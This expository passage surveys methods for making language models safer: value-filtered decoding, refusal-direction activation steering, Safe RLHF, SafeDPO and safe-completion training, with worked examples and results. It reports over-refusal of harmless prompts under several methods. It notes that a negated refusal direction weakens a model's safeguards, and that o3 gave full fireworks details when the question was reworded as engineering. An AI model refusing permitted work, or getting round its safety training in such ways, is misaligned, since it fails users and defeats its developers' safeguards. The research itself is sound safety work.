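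Because a harmless opening can still lead to an unsafe response, several newer methods score each token by its likely outcome. The value function is the probability, given the text so far, that the finished response will be safe:

$$V_t=P_\pi(\text{finished response is safe}\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

The probability is calculated as if the base model π writes the rest, so the same opening can have a high value for one model and a low value for another. The current value equals the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities for those tokens.

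The Gibbs policy uses the value to reweight every token ("policy" here means a rule for choosing the next token):

$$\pi_g(y_t)\propto\pi(y_t)\,e^{\lambda V_t}$$

This formula has the same form as the optimal model in RLHF, with the value in place of the reward and λ in place of 1/β. RLHF's version reweights whole responses, so calculating its constant Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, while the Gibbs policy needs only a sum over possible next tokens. At each step, the Gibbs policy gives the highest average value for a given KL divergence from the base model. Controlled decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues compare with their own method, approximates this policy by sampling a set of tokens from the base model, reweighting them and drawing one.

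Consider a library's chatbot whose safety policy forbids giving away the endings of novels. It has written "The detective" and has three possible next words. The probabilities and values are invented.

| Next word | Base probability | Value | Gibbs policy, λ = 2 | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| discovers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0 |
| questions | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| visits | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

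Each entry in the Gibbs column is the base probability multiplied by e<sup>2V</sup>, then divided by the sum of these products. The products are 1.09, 1.49 and 0.67, and their sum is 3.25. The riskiest word is now less likely, but its probability is still about a third. If the base model writes the rest of the response, the chance of a safe response rises from 0.515 to 0.66.

ARGS, another method in the comparison, takes the K most probable tokens, scores each by adding its weighted value to its probability (π + wV), and always picks the highest. In the example, ARGS picks "discovers" if w = 0.5, "questions" if w = 1 and "visits" if w = 2, so a moderate change in w can move the choice from the riskiest word to the safest.

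### Excluding tokens below a threshold

Einbinder and colleagues presented value-filtered decoding at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It excludes every token whose value is below a threshold c and otherwise changes the base model as little as possible. Formally, it looks for the next-token distribution q that solves

$$\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q(y_t)=0\;\text{ whenever }V_t<c$$

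The solution deletes the excluded tokens and scales up the rest:

$$\pi_c(y_t)=\frac{\pi(y_t)\,\mathbf 1\{V_t\ge c\}}{Z_c}$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and Z<sub>c</sub> is the total base probability of the tokens that remain. For any q that satisfies the constraint, KL(q‖π) equals KL(q‖π<sub>c</sub>) plus log(1/Z<sub>c</sub>). The second term does not depend on q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when q = π<sub>c</sub>, which proves that π<sub>c</sub> minimizes KL(q‖π) under the constraint.

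In the example, a threshold of 0.5 excludes "discovers". The other two words have a total probability of 0.4, so their new probabilities are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. "Questions" is still three times as likely as "visits", because the method keeps the base model's relative probabilities for acceptable words. The average value rises to 0.84.

The Gibbs policy can reach the same average with λ at about 6. It then gives "discovers" a 5% chance and makes "questions" only 1.2 times as likely as "visits". Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.78, slightly smaller than the threshold's 0.92, but the threshold rules out the riskiest word completely.

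A developer can also set λ separately at each step, just high enough for the average value to reach a target. With a target of 0.5, this method would apply no steering in the example, because the base model's average is already 0.515, and the model would still write "discovers" 60% of the time. The main argument for checking each token individually is that the average can be acceptable even when the most likely word is a bad one.

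If the true values are known, the threshold also guarantees that, after every token, the steered model's chance of finishing safely is at least c. Each permitted token has a value of at least c when the base model writes the rest, and excluding low-value tokens later can only raise that figure, because it removes the lowest numbers from an average. A developer may choose a low threshold to avoid disturbing ordinary answers, but this weakens the guarantee. A threshold of 0.2 guarantees only a 20% chance of a safe response, though the actual chance may be much higher.

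### Limiting needless changes

Sometimes the value falls below the threshold during a response that would have ended safely. The method then changes a response that needed no change. Einbinder and colleagues derive a limit on how often this happens. If p(x) is the probability that the base model answers prompt x safely, then

$$P(V_t<c\text{ at some point}\mid\text{safe response})\;\le\;\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\,\Big|\,\text{safe response}\right]$$

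The proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits how often a fair game can ever produce a large win. Simple counting shows why the claim holds. Suppose the base model answers every prompt safely 95% of the time and the threshold is 0.2. Out of 1,000 responses, 950 end safely and 50 don't. Among the responses whose value ever falls below 0.2, fewer than one in five end safely, so there are at least four unsafe responses for each safe one. Since only 50 responses are unsafe, at most 12.5 safe responses can be affected, or about 1.3% of the 950.

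The limit is less useful for prompts that often lead to unsafe responses. With the same threshold, the limit is 25% if the base model answers safely half the time. If the base model answers safely only one time in ten, the limit exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative.

In practice nobody knows the true value, so a developer has to estimate it. Einbinder and colleagues train a small neural network on the language model's activations, much like the probes that some filters use. Errors in the estimate break the proofs of both the safety floor and the limit on needless changes. The researchers restore a version of the limit by calibration:

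1. Collect responses from the base model to new prompts and keep the safe ones.
2. For each safe response, record the lowest estimated value that it reaches at any token.
3. Choose the highest threshold that affects no more than a permitted share of these responses.

With 860 safe responses and a permitted rate α of 5%, the rule lets at most 42 of them fall below the threshold. The chance of needlessly changing a new safe response is then at most 5%, however poor the estimates are. But a poor estimator forces the threshold down and makes the method less effective.

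Calibration does not restore the safety floor, because a token with a high estimate can have a low true value. The guarantee also holds only if new prompts resemble those in the calibration set. A developer who calibrates on ordinary questions can't rely on the 5% figure for a very different group of users.

### From the formula to a working system

Calculating a value for every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so the system uses rejection sampling. The base model draws one token, and the system accepts it if its estimated value is at least the threshold c. If not, the base model draws up to 39 more, and the system takes the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it takes the one with the highest estimate. A safe response whose value never falls below c is left exactly as the base model wrote it.

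The fallback matters when the base model is nearly certain to write something unsafe. In the library example, acceptable words make up 40% of the probability, so 40 failures in a row would almost never happen. If they made up 1%, all 40 draws would fail about two-thirds of the time. In the experiments, fewer than 10% of responses needed the fallback in nearly all settings. The exception was the most aggressive setting on the HH-RLHF dataset, where about 70% needed it.

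Einbinder and colleagues ran their experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B, using prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets for training or testing model safety. They compared value-filtered decoding with ordinary sampling, ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, which approximates the Gibbs policy by rejection sampling. All the steering methods used the same value estimates. A Llama-3.1-8B judge labelled the responses.

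The table shows the results on HH-RLHF, where the judge rated 84% of the base model's responses harmless.

| Permitted rate of needless changes (α) | Harmless responses | Helpful responses | Responses left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% |

Safety did not improve at the strictest limit on needless changes. Most of the gain came as the limit rose from 5% to 45%, and at 45% the method changed more than half of all responses. The limit therefore works as described, but a developer who wants a large safety gain has to accept a loose limit.

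The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret. Under the judge's instructions, an answer is helpful if it gives the user what they asked for, even when the request is harmful, so a successful safety method should lower the score somewhat. The decline is also small compared with the statistical error of about 3.5 points on each figure.

The same 8B judge labelled both the data used to train the value estimator and the test responses. Part of the improvement could therefore come from avoiding text that this judge labels unsafe, whether or not it is harmful. For example, the judge is instructed to label any response containing a slur as unsafe, even one that quotes the slur to condemn it. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91% of a sample of 280 responses, so its labels are reasonably good, though they are not independent of the method.

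Steering can also make a response worse, because the new continuation may contain a problem that the original avoided. The researchers show six pairs of responses from before and after steering. Three change from unsafe to safe, and three change from safe to unsafe. The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so the even split is not an error rate.

A further experiment added random noise to the value estimates. In theory, an error matters to a threshold only if it moves a token across it, so a threshold is more robust than the Gibbs policy only when few likely tokens have values near the threshold. With the library example's threshold of 0.5, errors of up to 0.1 would change nothing. If the threshold were 0.75, an error of 0.1 could exclude "questions" and give all the probability to "visits", whereas the same error would move at most 10% of the Gibbs policy's probability when λ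 = 2.

The next table gives the share of harmless responses without noise and with the heaviest noise, whose standard deviation was twice that of the estimates within a response.

| Dataset | Base model | Value-filtered, no noise | Value-filtered, heavy noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
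| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

Value-filtered decoding was safer than controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 comparisons, counting the intermediate noise levels, but the comparison set a forceful version of value-filtered decoding against a mild version of controlled decoding. Controlled decoding ran with λ = 0.2, the gentlest of the five settings in the main experiments, because the researchers wanted both methods to meet a similar constraint. On PKU-SafeRLHF, value-filtered decoding ran at a permitted rate of 85%. Noise also lowered its score on that dataset by 6 points but did not lower the score of controlled decoding. The results show that value-filtered decoding keeps much of its benefit when the estimates are noisy, but they don't show that it is the more robust method.

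The clearest advantage of value-filtered decoding is that it preserves more of the base model's writing. ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS changed every response in the tests, and at the same level of safety, their text was further from the base model's. Value-filtered decoding balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as they did, and better in some cases.

A developer can also use such scores to choose among finished responses, as in best-of-N. Beam search can reject partial responses for other reasons, such as matching unsafe training documents.

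### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering works inside the model. Researchers have found that some behaviours, including refusal, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. To find it, a developer runs the model on a set of harmful prompts H and a set of harmless prompts N, records the activations h(x) at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

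$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h(x)$$

While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of this direction to the activations at the same layer:

$$h'=h+s\,r$$

Later layers then receive activations more like those from a harmful prompt, so a safety-trained model becomes more likely to refuse. The number s sets the strength of the steering. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, a large positive s can make the model refuse harmless requests as well, and a negative s weakens its refusals. Anyone who can edit an open model's activations can therefore use the same direction to make the model less safe.

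The choice of prompts affects what the direction represents. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject and in how the model responds, so a direction computed by comparing them mixes the two. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses only harmful prompts and subtracts the average for those the model answered from the average for those it refused. The resulting direction should depend more on refusal and less on topic.

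Researchers can also find a direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes strengthening one such feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model refused more unsafe prompts, including in attacks spread over several turns, but the change could damage unrelated abilities.

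Supporters of steering want to redirect responses, so refusal is a crude goal for the method. Ghosh and colleagues therefore developed SafeSteer, which uses a separate direction for each category of harm and is meant to give safe answers that stay on the user's topic. They don't need matching sets of safe and unsafe answers to find the directions. In examples from the preprint, *SafeSteer* (2025), they took directions from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and added them, with s set to 0.5, to the original version, which lacks the chat version's safety training. The prompts were about hate speech. In most of the examples, the steered model avoided the harmful request without refusing outright and kept discussing the subject. In some cases it still produced unsafe text, though less than before.

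This approach may help less with a model that already tends to refuse. Kwon and colleagues tested SafeSteer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of responses that offered the user an alternative rose only from 13% to 15%. Their own method, ALTSTEER, raised it to 80%. ALTSTEER adds a second direction, which they found by comparing refusals that include an explanation and an alternative with refusals that include neither. They remove any component of this second direction that lies along the refusal direction.

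The software then changes the two strengths as the model writes. For Llama 3.1, the refusal direction starts at a strength of 1.5 and the alternative direction at 1.0. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the refusal direction has dropped to 0.75 and the alternative direction has risen to 1.5. The response should therefore begin by declining and then move towards something useful.

ALTSTEER raised the share of responses with a safe alternative from 22% to 61% across four sets of harmful requests. But 18% of the steered model's alternatives contained unsafe material, compared with 9% before steering. Because the steered model also offered many more alternatives, the share of all responses with an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. These figures leave out unsafe responses that offered no alternative, so they do not show whether the model became less safe overall. Still,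 a model that says more after refusing has more chances to say something harmful. ALTSTEER made almost no difference on Qwen2.5, which already offered safe alternatives 84% of the time.

### Deciding when to steer

Adding a refusal direction to every response makes ordinary answers worse. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that it lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 22 percentage points on four small models. Most recent methods therefore steer conditionally, only when the activations suggest a harmful request.

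*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced this idea with a method called CAST, which uses a second direction, the condition vector, to recognise harmful prompts. CAST adds the refusal direction if the similarity between the prompt's activations and the condition vector crosses a threshold.

Newer methods adjust the strength as well. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) presents a method for models that also accept inputs such as images. It subtracts a neutral average μ from the activations and measures how far the result points along the refusal direction d, which has length 1:

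$$\text{strength}=\max\big(0,\;\langle h-\mu,\,d\rangle\big)$$

If the measurement points towards refusal, the steering strength increases with it. Otherwise, the strength is zero and the model writes as usual. *FineSteer* (2026) goes further and builds a new steering direction for each query.

Canesse and colleagues tested how precisely such methods work. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that it had answered, and for each prompt they created 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. A good method should make the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the harmless ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AdaSteer adjusts its strength according to signs of harm, and AlphaSteer learns adjustments meant to leave ordinary prompts unaffected.

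| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Unconditional steering | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

All four methods greatly increased refusals of harmful prompts, and the conditional ones did less damage than unconditional steering. But even the best of them made the model refuse about a quarter of the similar harmless prompts. CAST lowered the score on those prompts by 26 points but barely affected MMLU, so the damage can go undetected on a general exam. Results were better on some models. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaSteer made the model refuse 92.5% of the harmful prompts and answer 94.2% of the harmless ones, though it lost 5 points on MMLU.

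Kwon and colleagues got a very different result for CAST on the same Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. They used CAST's own search procedure to choose the layer and threshold, and the resulting condition classified many mathematics questions as harmful. Canesse and colleagues tuned every method on a separate set of prompts. The paper that introduced CAST also warns that the method is very sensitive to its settings. A developer can tune steering for each use, as supporters say, but these results suggest that careful tuning is required.

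Conditional steering, like a filter, depends on recognising harmful requests. ALTSTEER decides whether to steer based on the average similarity between the prompt's activations and the refusal direction across all layers. On Llama 3.1, about 96% of the prompts that triggered steering were harmful, but the check missed 23.5% of harmful prompts. Kwon and colleagues accepted these misses to protect answers to harmless prompts. A version that used only the last layer missed 11%, but a larger share of the prompts it steered were harmless.

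CAST checks the model's activations only while the model reads the prompt (*C-ΔΘ*, 2026). This saves computation, but if the prompt looks harmless, CAST won't react when the response later becomes unsafe. Value-filtered decoding checks every token, so it can still redirect the response, provided its value estimate falls before the harmful text appears.

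## The case for penalising unsafe text in preference training

Unlike filters and steering, a safety penalty changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model keeps its effect, including open models that people download and run without a filter. The developer applies the penalty once, during training, and it adds no computation to each response. Supporters also argue that a model can learn to write a better answer in place of the unsafe text, which a filter can't do.

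Ordinary preference training doesn't reliably reduce unsafe output. When annotators pick the more helpful of two answers to a dangerous question, they often pick the unsafe one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BSO* that training on such data can reward unsafe behaviour. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on helpfulness labels alone, and only 14.5% of its responses to a set of unsafe prompts were harmless. Researchers have therefore added a separate safety signal to the training objective.

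### Separate reward and cost models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that most later methods modify. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

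The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, which gives more harmful responses higher numbers. If y<sub>a</sub> is the more harmful response in a pair and y<sub>b</sub> the less harmful one, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_C=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(C(y_a)-C(y_b))+\log\sigma(s_a C(y_a))+\log\sigma(s_b C(y_b))\big]$$

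where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term puts the two responses in the right order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

Ideally the model would never write a response with a positive cost. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee for every possible response, so they limit the average cost instead:

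$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

A larger d means the average cost must be lower. The method keeps the KL penalty from ordinary RLHF and handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets how much reward to subtract for each unit of cost. The language model learns to maximise R − λC, while λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

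Suppose response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and response B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. A wins on helpfulness alone. When the cost is multiplied by λ and subtracted from the reward, A scores 3 − 2λ and B scores 2 + λ, so B wins once λ exceeds 1/3.

The standard way to adjust λ, which *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes, is to move it in the direction of the violation and never let it fall below zero:

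$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb E[C]+d)\big)$$

The table follows this rule with d = 0 and a step size η of 0.1, for a model that always gives the higher-scoring response.

| Step | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Response given | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | A | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | A | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | B | −1 | 0.3 |
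| 4 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | A | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | B | −1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | B | −1 | 0.3 |

Steps 4 to 6 then repeat forever. Their average cost is zero, which meets the limit, but the model gives the unsafe response one time in three. If training stopped at step 4, the finished model would always give it.

A real model changes gradually, and the KL penalty encourages it to keep some probability on both responses, so the swings are usually milder. But costs are still averaged, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. A model that gives A a third of the time and B the rest has an average cost of zero. Raising d to 0.5 cuts A's permitted share to a sixth.

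Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The share of its responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges found the final model more helpful. Some of that improvement came from new data. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model with prompts meant to elicit harmful responses and added the successful ones to its training set. A tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks went into the evaluation.

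Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with fixed weights. They trained models to maximise R − νC for seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. In theory, a developer who knew the right λ in advance could fix it and get the same optimal model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that the optimal model's average cost never rises as λ increases, so a developer can search for the right value by raising λ when the cost is too high and lowering it when the cost is too low. The multiplier's practical advantage is that training does this search automatically.

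### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that a moving multiplier guarantees safety only on average over the course of training, as in the table above, while a developer releases one final model. They fix λ and apply the penalty only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[R]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb E[C]-c_0\big)$$

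Here c<sub>0</sub> is the limit. In the two-response example, let p be the share of A and set c<sub>0</sub> to zero. The average reward is 2 + p and the average cost is 3p − 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, any λ above 1/3 makes p = 1/3 the best choice, which puts the average cost exactly at the limit. With an ordinary fixed weight, the best p is 0 if the weight is above 1/3 and 1 if it is below. The new penalty is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of λ.

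Pandit and colleagues also prove that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R<sub>max</sub>/ε, where R<sub>max</sub> bounds the reward. This holds because a model gains from breaking the limit only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty, and the extra reward is bounded. With a largest reward of 3 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires a λ of 30, about ninety times what the example needs. In their experiments, they choose a moderate λ by trial instead. The guarantee covers only the average across responses, so "certifiable" doesn't mean that each response is safe.

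Pandit and colleagues also object to Safe RLHF's cost model. Five responses to one prompt produce ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels. The comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero, into the unsafe range, just because the other responses are safer. They also found that the model reacted to individual words. For example, it gave a high cost to a response that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith.

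A classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples replaced the old cost model. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the old cost model passed only 94 as safe, while the new classifier passed 786. Human experts confirmed that 714 of those 786 were safe, so the old model had rejected more than 600 safe responses.

Dai and colleagues had found the opposite. Training with a safety classifier's scores as the cost improved harmlessness much less than training with their combined cost model. Their final cost model was 86% accurate on their own test data. The two teams used different data, so the quality of the labels and how closely the labelled data resembles the test prompts may matter more than the form of the loss.

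In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues' model beat Safe RLHF 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. On harmlessness, it was roughly level with two versions of SACPO (52% and 51%), which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The model differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

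### Safety labels inside DPO

SafeDPO doesn't need the reward model, cost model and reinforcement learning that all of these methods need. Kim and colleagues return to the strict rule that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, and give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. In the reweighting formula for RLHF's optimal model, only a reward of minus infinity cuts a response's probability to zero, so the optimal model never gives an unsafe response.

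Nobody can train on an infinite number directly, but its effect on a preference pair is simple: a safe response must always beat an unsafe one. Kim and colleagues therefore edit the dataset before training:

1. If the preferred response is safe, they keep the pair.
2. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the labels.
3. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair.

The library chatbot, for example, must not give away endings. A user asks what happens to the detective, and the annotator prefers a response that reveals the murderer to one that describes only the opening chapters. SafeDPO reverses this preference, so training favours the response without the spoiler.

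The method then uses the DPO loss with an added margin m, which applies only when a safe response is paired with an unsafe one. As before, Δ(y) is how far a response's log-probability has moved from the reference model:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)-m\,(h_l-h_w)\big)\Big]$$

The label h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the log-probabilities have moved as in the Python example, by +2 for the better response and −3 for the worse, with β = 0.1. A margin of 2 lowers the expression inside σ from 0.5 to −1.5, which raises the weight on the next update from 0.38 to 0.82. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the two log-probabilities after ordinary DPO would have slowed down.

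Nguyen and colleagues obtain the same margin term by applying the DPO derivation to a reward that subtracts a fixed penalty, r − C·s, where s is 1 for an unsafe response and C is a constant. The margin m then equals C. They also explain why a developer shouldn't choose an enormous C. For mixed pairs, their loss contains a factor of e<sup>C</sup> or e<sup>−C</sup>. With C = 20, these are about 500 million and 2 billionths, so some updates explode and others vanish. Swapping and discarding pairs has the same effect on their order as a very large penalty, without putting a large number into the calculation.

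### What the SafeDPO proof assumes

Kim and colleagues prove that as a finite penalty C grows, the optimal model approaches the one that never gives an unsafe response. The proof assumes that rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, and that the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ on every prompt. A refusal is always possible, so they consider the second assumption mild. To keep the total probability of unsafe responses below ε, it is enough that

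$$C\;\ge\;(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

The penalty C must be at least 6.15 if rewards span 5 points, β is 0.1, the reference model is safe at least 1% of the time, and the target is one unsafe response in a thousand. Most of that offsets the range of rewards, and the reference model's poor safety adds only 0.46.

They also prove that the finite margin does not change the optimal model, because that model already puts an infinite gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses.

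These results apply to the best possible model under correct safety labels. Real training uses a limited set of pairs and stops long before any gap is infinite. Widening the gap within a pair also doesn't determine which outputs gain the lost probability, a problem known as likelihood displacement.

### How SafeDPO performed

Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and tested on 3,000 prompts from the same dataset. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project rated about 97% of SafeDPO's responses harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. Results were similar for models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Safety was already high with no margin, so most of the benefit came from editing the pairs. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

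*XSTest*, with its 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, gives a fuller comparison. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

| Training method | False refusals of safe prompts | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
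| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the bad examples helped only a little, so training seems to require examples that mark the unsafe response as the worse one. SafeDPO gave no harmful responses to the 200 unsafe prompts, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. It refused 31 of the safe prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict rule, which may lead the model to avoid anything that resembles an unsafe response.

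The human ratings weaken the claim that training teaches helpful safe answers. Five annotators rated responses to 100 questions. The model before safety training scored 0.43 for safety and 0.87 for helpfulness. SafeDPO scored 0.94 and 0.50, almost the same as Safe RLHF at 0.93 and 0.50. Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable if annotators count compliance with a harmful request as helpful. GPT-4, by contrast, rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, but Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours safer responses even when asked only about helpfulness.

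Later work adjusts the strength of the training signal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that safety training with DPO overfits because the model learns one response in a pair better than the other, and they vary the strength applied to each. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) note in *Cat-DPO* that a model trained with a single safety signal can look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. They give each category its own margin, which adapts during training.

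### Testing the model before accepting it

A developer might want to know how likely it is that training has failed. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) split the prompts into a training set and a held-out test set. During training, they use a multiplier as in Safe RLHF, but add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They make the limit stricter in this way so that the model is more likely to pass the test on the held-out prompts.

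For the test, they measure the cost of the trained model's responses to the m held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound on the true average:

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here C̄ is the measured average, s is the standard deviation, t comes from Student's t-distribution, and δ is the permitted chance of error. If U is at or below the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can collect more data or keep the base model.

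Suppose the limit is zero, the measured average is −0.10, the standard deviation is 2 and δ is 10%. With 400 prompts, U is about 0.03 and the model fails, even though its measured average is below the limit. With 4,000 prompts and the same average, U is about −0.06 and the model passes.

The chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit is then at most δ. This guarantee covers harm only as far as the learned cost model recognises it. It also requires prompts in use to follow the same distribution as the test prompts, but an attacker will deliberately choose unusual ones. In the proof, "No Solution Found" is safe by definition, but a developer who then keeps the base model may be keeping a less safe one.

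In 30 repetitions with δ set to 10%, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every trained model passed its test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In a further comparison with five limits, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest and the new method met all five, though each method was run only once per limit.

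### From judging the request to judging the output

OpenAI's safe-completion training addresses the complaint that safety training mostly produces refusals. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to comply fully if they judged a request acceptable and to refuse otherwise. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show the weakness of this approach with o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. When a question about fireworks was worded like an engineering exercise, o3 gave full technical details, but it refused a more suspicious wording of the same question. Many questions in biology and computer security are dual-use, meaning that the same request could come from a student or an attacker, and the wording alone is often not enough to distinguish them.

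The test under the new policy is whether a response would make it materially easier to cause harm. A question about how car thieves operate, for example, may get a broad overview of well-known methods. The model still declines politely if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

Training begins with fine-tuning on example responses. A reasoning model receives the written policy with each prompt and chooses between answering fully, giving only safe high-level help, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt before training on the result, so the new model has to learn to recall and apply it. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

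$$r=h\cdot s$$

The safety score s is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's underlying needs with useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

The scores below are invented, for possible answers to the question about car thieves.

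| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| General overview and advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a severe violation earns zero however helpful the response is, whereas under R − λC a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty λC. But a bare refusal also earns zero, the same as full harmful instructions, so training moves the model away from giving instructions only if it can find a safe response that is at least somewhat helpful. A mild violation can also earn more than a safe refusal.

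### Safe-completions against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, with o3, which had refusal training.

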